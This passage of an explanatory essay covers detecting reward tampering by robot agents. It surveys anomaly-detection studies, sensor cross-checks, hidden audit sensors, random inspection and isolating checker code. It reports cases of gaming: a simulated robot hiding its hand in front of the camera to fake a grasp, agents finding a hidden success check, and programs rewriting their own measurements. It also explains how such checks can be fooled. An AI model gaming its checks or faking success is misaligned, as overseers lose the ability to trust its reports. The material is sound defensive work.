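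This worked best on a dataset of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, though it was far from perfect. It also beat simple baselines on a dataset about modified text. On the fourth dataset, where a wrong program can pass its test cases, the baselines did better. On the vault dataset, four methods beat the baselines. According to the paper's text, none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, all four did.

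The idea could be adapted to a robot's checker. The trusted examples would be tasks whose results a person had measured by hand. The disagreements would be cases such as the camera finding a cup on the shelf when the scale registered no extra weight. The detector would then look for similar activations in cases where both sensors agreed. This would require access to the agent's activations, and the text experiments don't show whether it would work on a robot.

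Later results are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors learned the models' typical activations when answering easy questions correctly, then flagged unusual activations on harder questions. One detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked well across every model and task.

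Detection was easier in an earlier version that used only one name for each behaviour, apparently because the detectors were recognising the name. In the same way, a robot's detector might learn to recognise the lighting if all the trusted recordings were made during the day and all the others at night.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also start from the problem that the training examples can fit more than one rule. They train a model to learn several possible rules instead of one, and they have applied the method to the tampering benchmark. A checker could return "undetermined" when the rules disagree.

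### When someone outside interferes

Outsiders can deliberately make depth sensors give false readings, so a checker shouldn't trust a reading just because it looks clean. The defences below are based on geometry and ordinary physics, not on published trials with robot checkers.

The first is to compare sensors. If a cup is 8 cm wide and one metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, it spans 48 pixels. If the depth sensor places it at 0.8 m but it still spans 48 pixels in the colour image, it would have to be 6.4 cm wide, so the two measurements can't both be right for that cup. A scale adds a comparison that doesn't involve light.

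The checker can also compare readings over time. If the arm moves at no more than 1 m per second and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, a cup in the gripper can move at most 3.3 cm between pictures. A jump of 20 cm would require a speed of 6 m per second. If a cup appears on the shelf, earlier pictures should show the arm carrying it there, and the checker can look back for them.

The scene also has to be physically plausible. A solid cup rests on something, doesn't overlap the board, and hides the wall behind it. The robot can test this by moving its hand in front of the cup. The arm's joint angles show which pixels the hand should cover, and the cup should disappear from those pixels and reappear when the hand moves away.

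Innocent events can also cause a failed test, such as a person moving the cup by hand. A failed test should therefore count as "undetermined", and someone should go and look at the shelf. An outsider might still be able to stop the robot by repeatedly causing failures, so the robot needs a safe way to wait.

### Keeping part of the check out of training

The best-supported safeguard is to keep one measurement out of the reward. In *CriticHack*, the simulator's hidden state revealed the wrong drawers. Bai and colleagues also withheld their scores from the agent. On a real robot, a depth camera or a scale could provide this measurement if its readings never affected the reward.

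Developers can easily break this separation by accident. If they train 50 versions of an agent and keep the one that scores highest on the hidden camera's checks, they are optimising against that camera, though much less intensively than in training. Using one sensor to choose between versions and another for the final audit would be safer. A hidden sensor also catches only the false scenes that it can distinguish from true ones, so a second depth camera next to the first would miss nearly everything the first one missed.

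In 2017, OpenAI's simulated robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Changing the viewpoint should make such tricks harder. Suppose the checker picks one of eight camera positions at random, and a false grasp looks real from only one of them. The trick then passes 12.5% of the time, so it still earns more reward than real grasping if the robot manages a real grasp in only 10% of its early attempts. Requiring two different views to agree would remove the reward for this trick. This is a geometric argument, and a trial is still needed to show how well the method works in training.

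If one success claim in ten is false, physically inspecting 22 claims at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. A person who inspects 5% of claims would reach 22 inspections after about 440 claims, and one who inspects 20% would reach it after about 110. The person has to choose the claims at random and look before anyone moves the cup. The agent also mustn't be able to tell which claims will be inspected.

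Inspection changes the agent's behaviour only if the results affect its reward. Suppose a false claim earns 1 when nobody inspects it, and an honest admission of failure earns 0. With a 5% chance of inspection, the penalty for a false claim must be more than 19 for honesty to earn more on average. A penalty that large could also make the agent reluctant to claim real successes. None of the robot studies described here reports a trial of this scheme.

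Separate control of the checker's data and code addresses a different risk, that an agent could edit the checker and pass without arranging the cup at all. The programs in the vault dataset could similarly rewrite their own measurements. In one case, agents found a hidden success check among their files, so the risk isn't purely theoretical, though one case can't show how common it is. The checker can run on its own computer, receive readings directly from its sensors, and store them where the agent has no permission to read or change them. Someone other than the agent should also approve changes to the checker's code and calibration, since adding 20 cm to the shelf's recorded height would let a cup held in mid-air pass.
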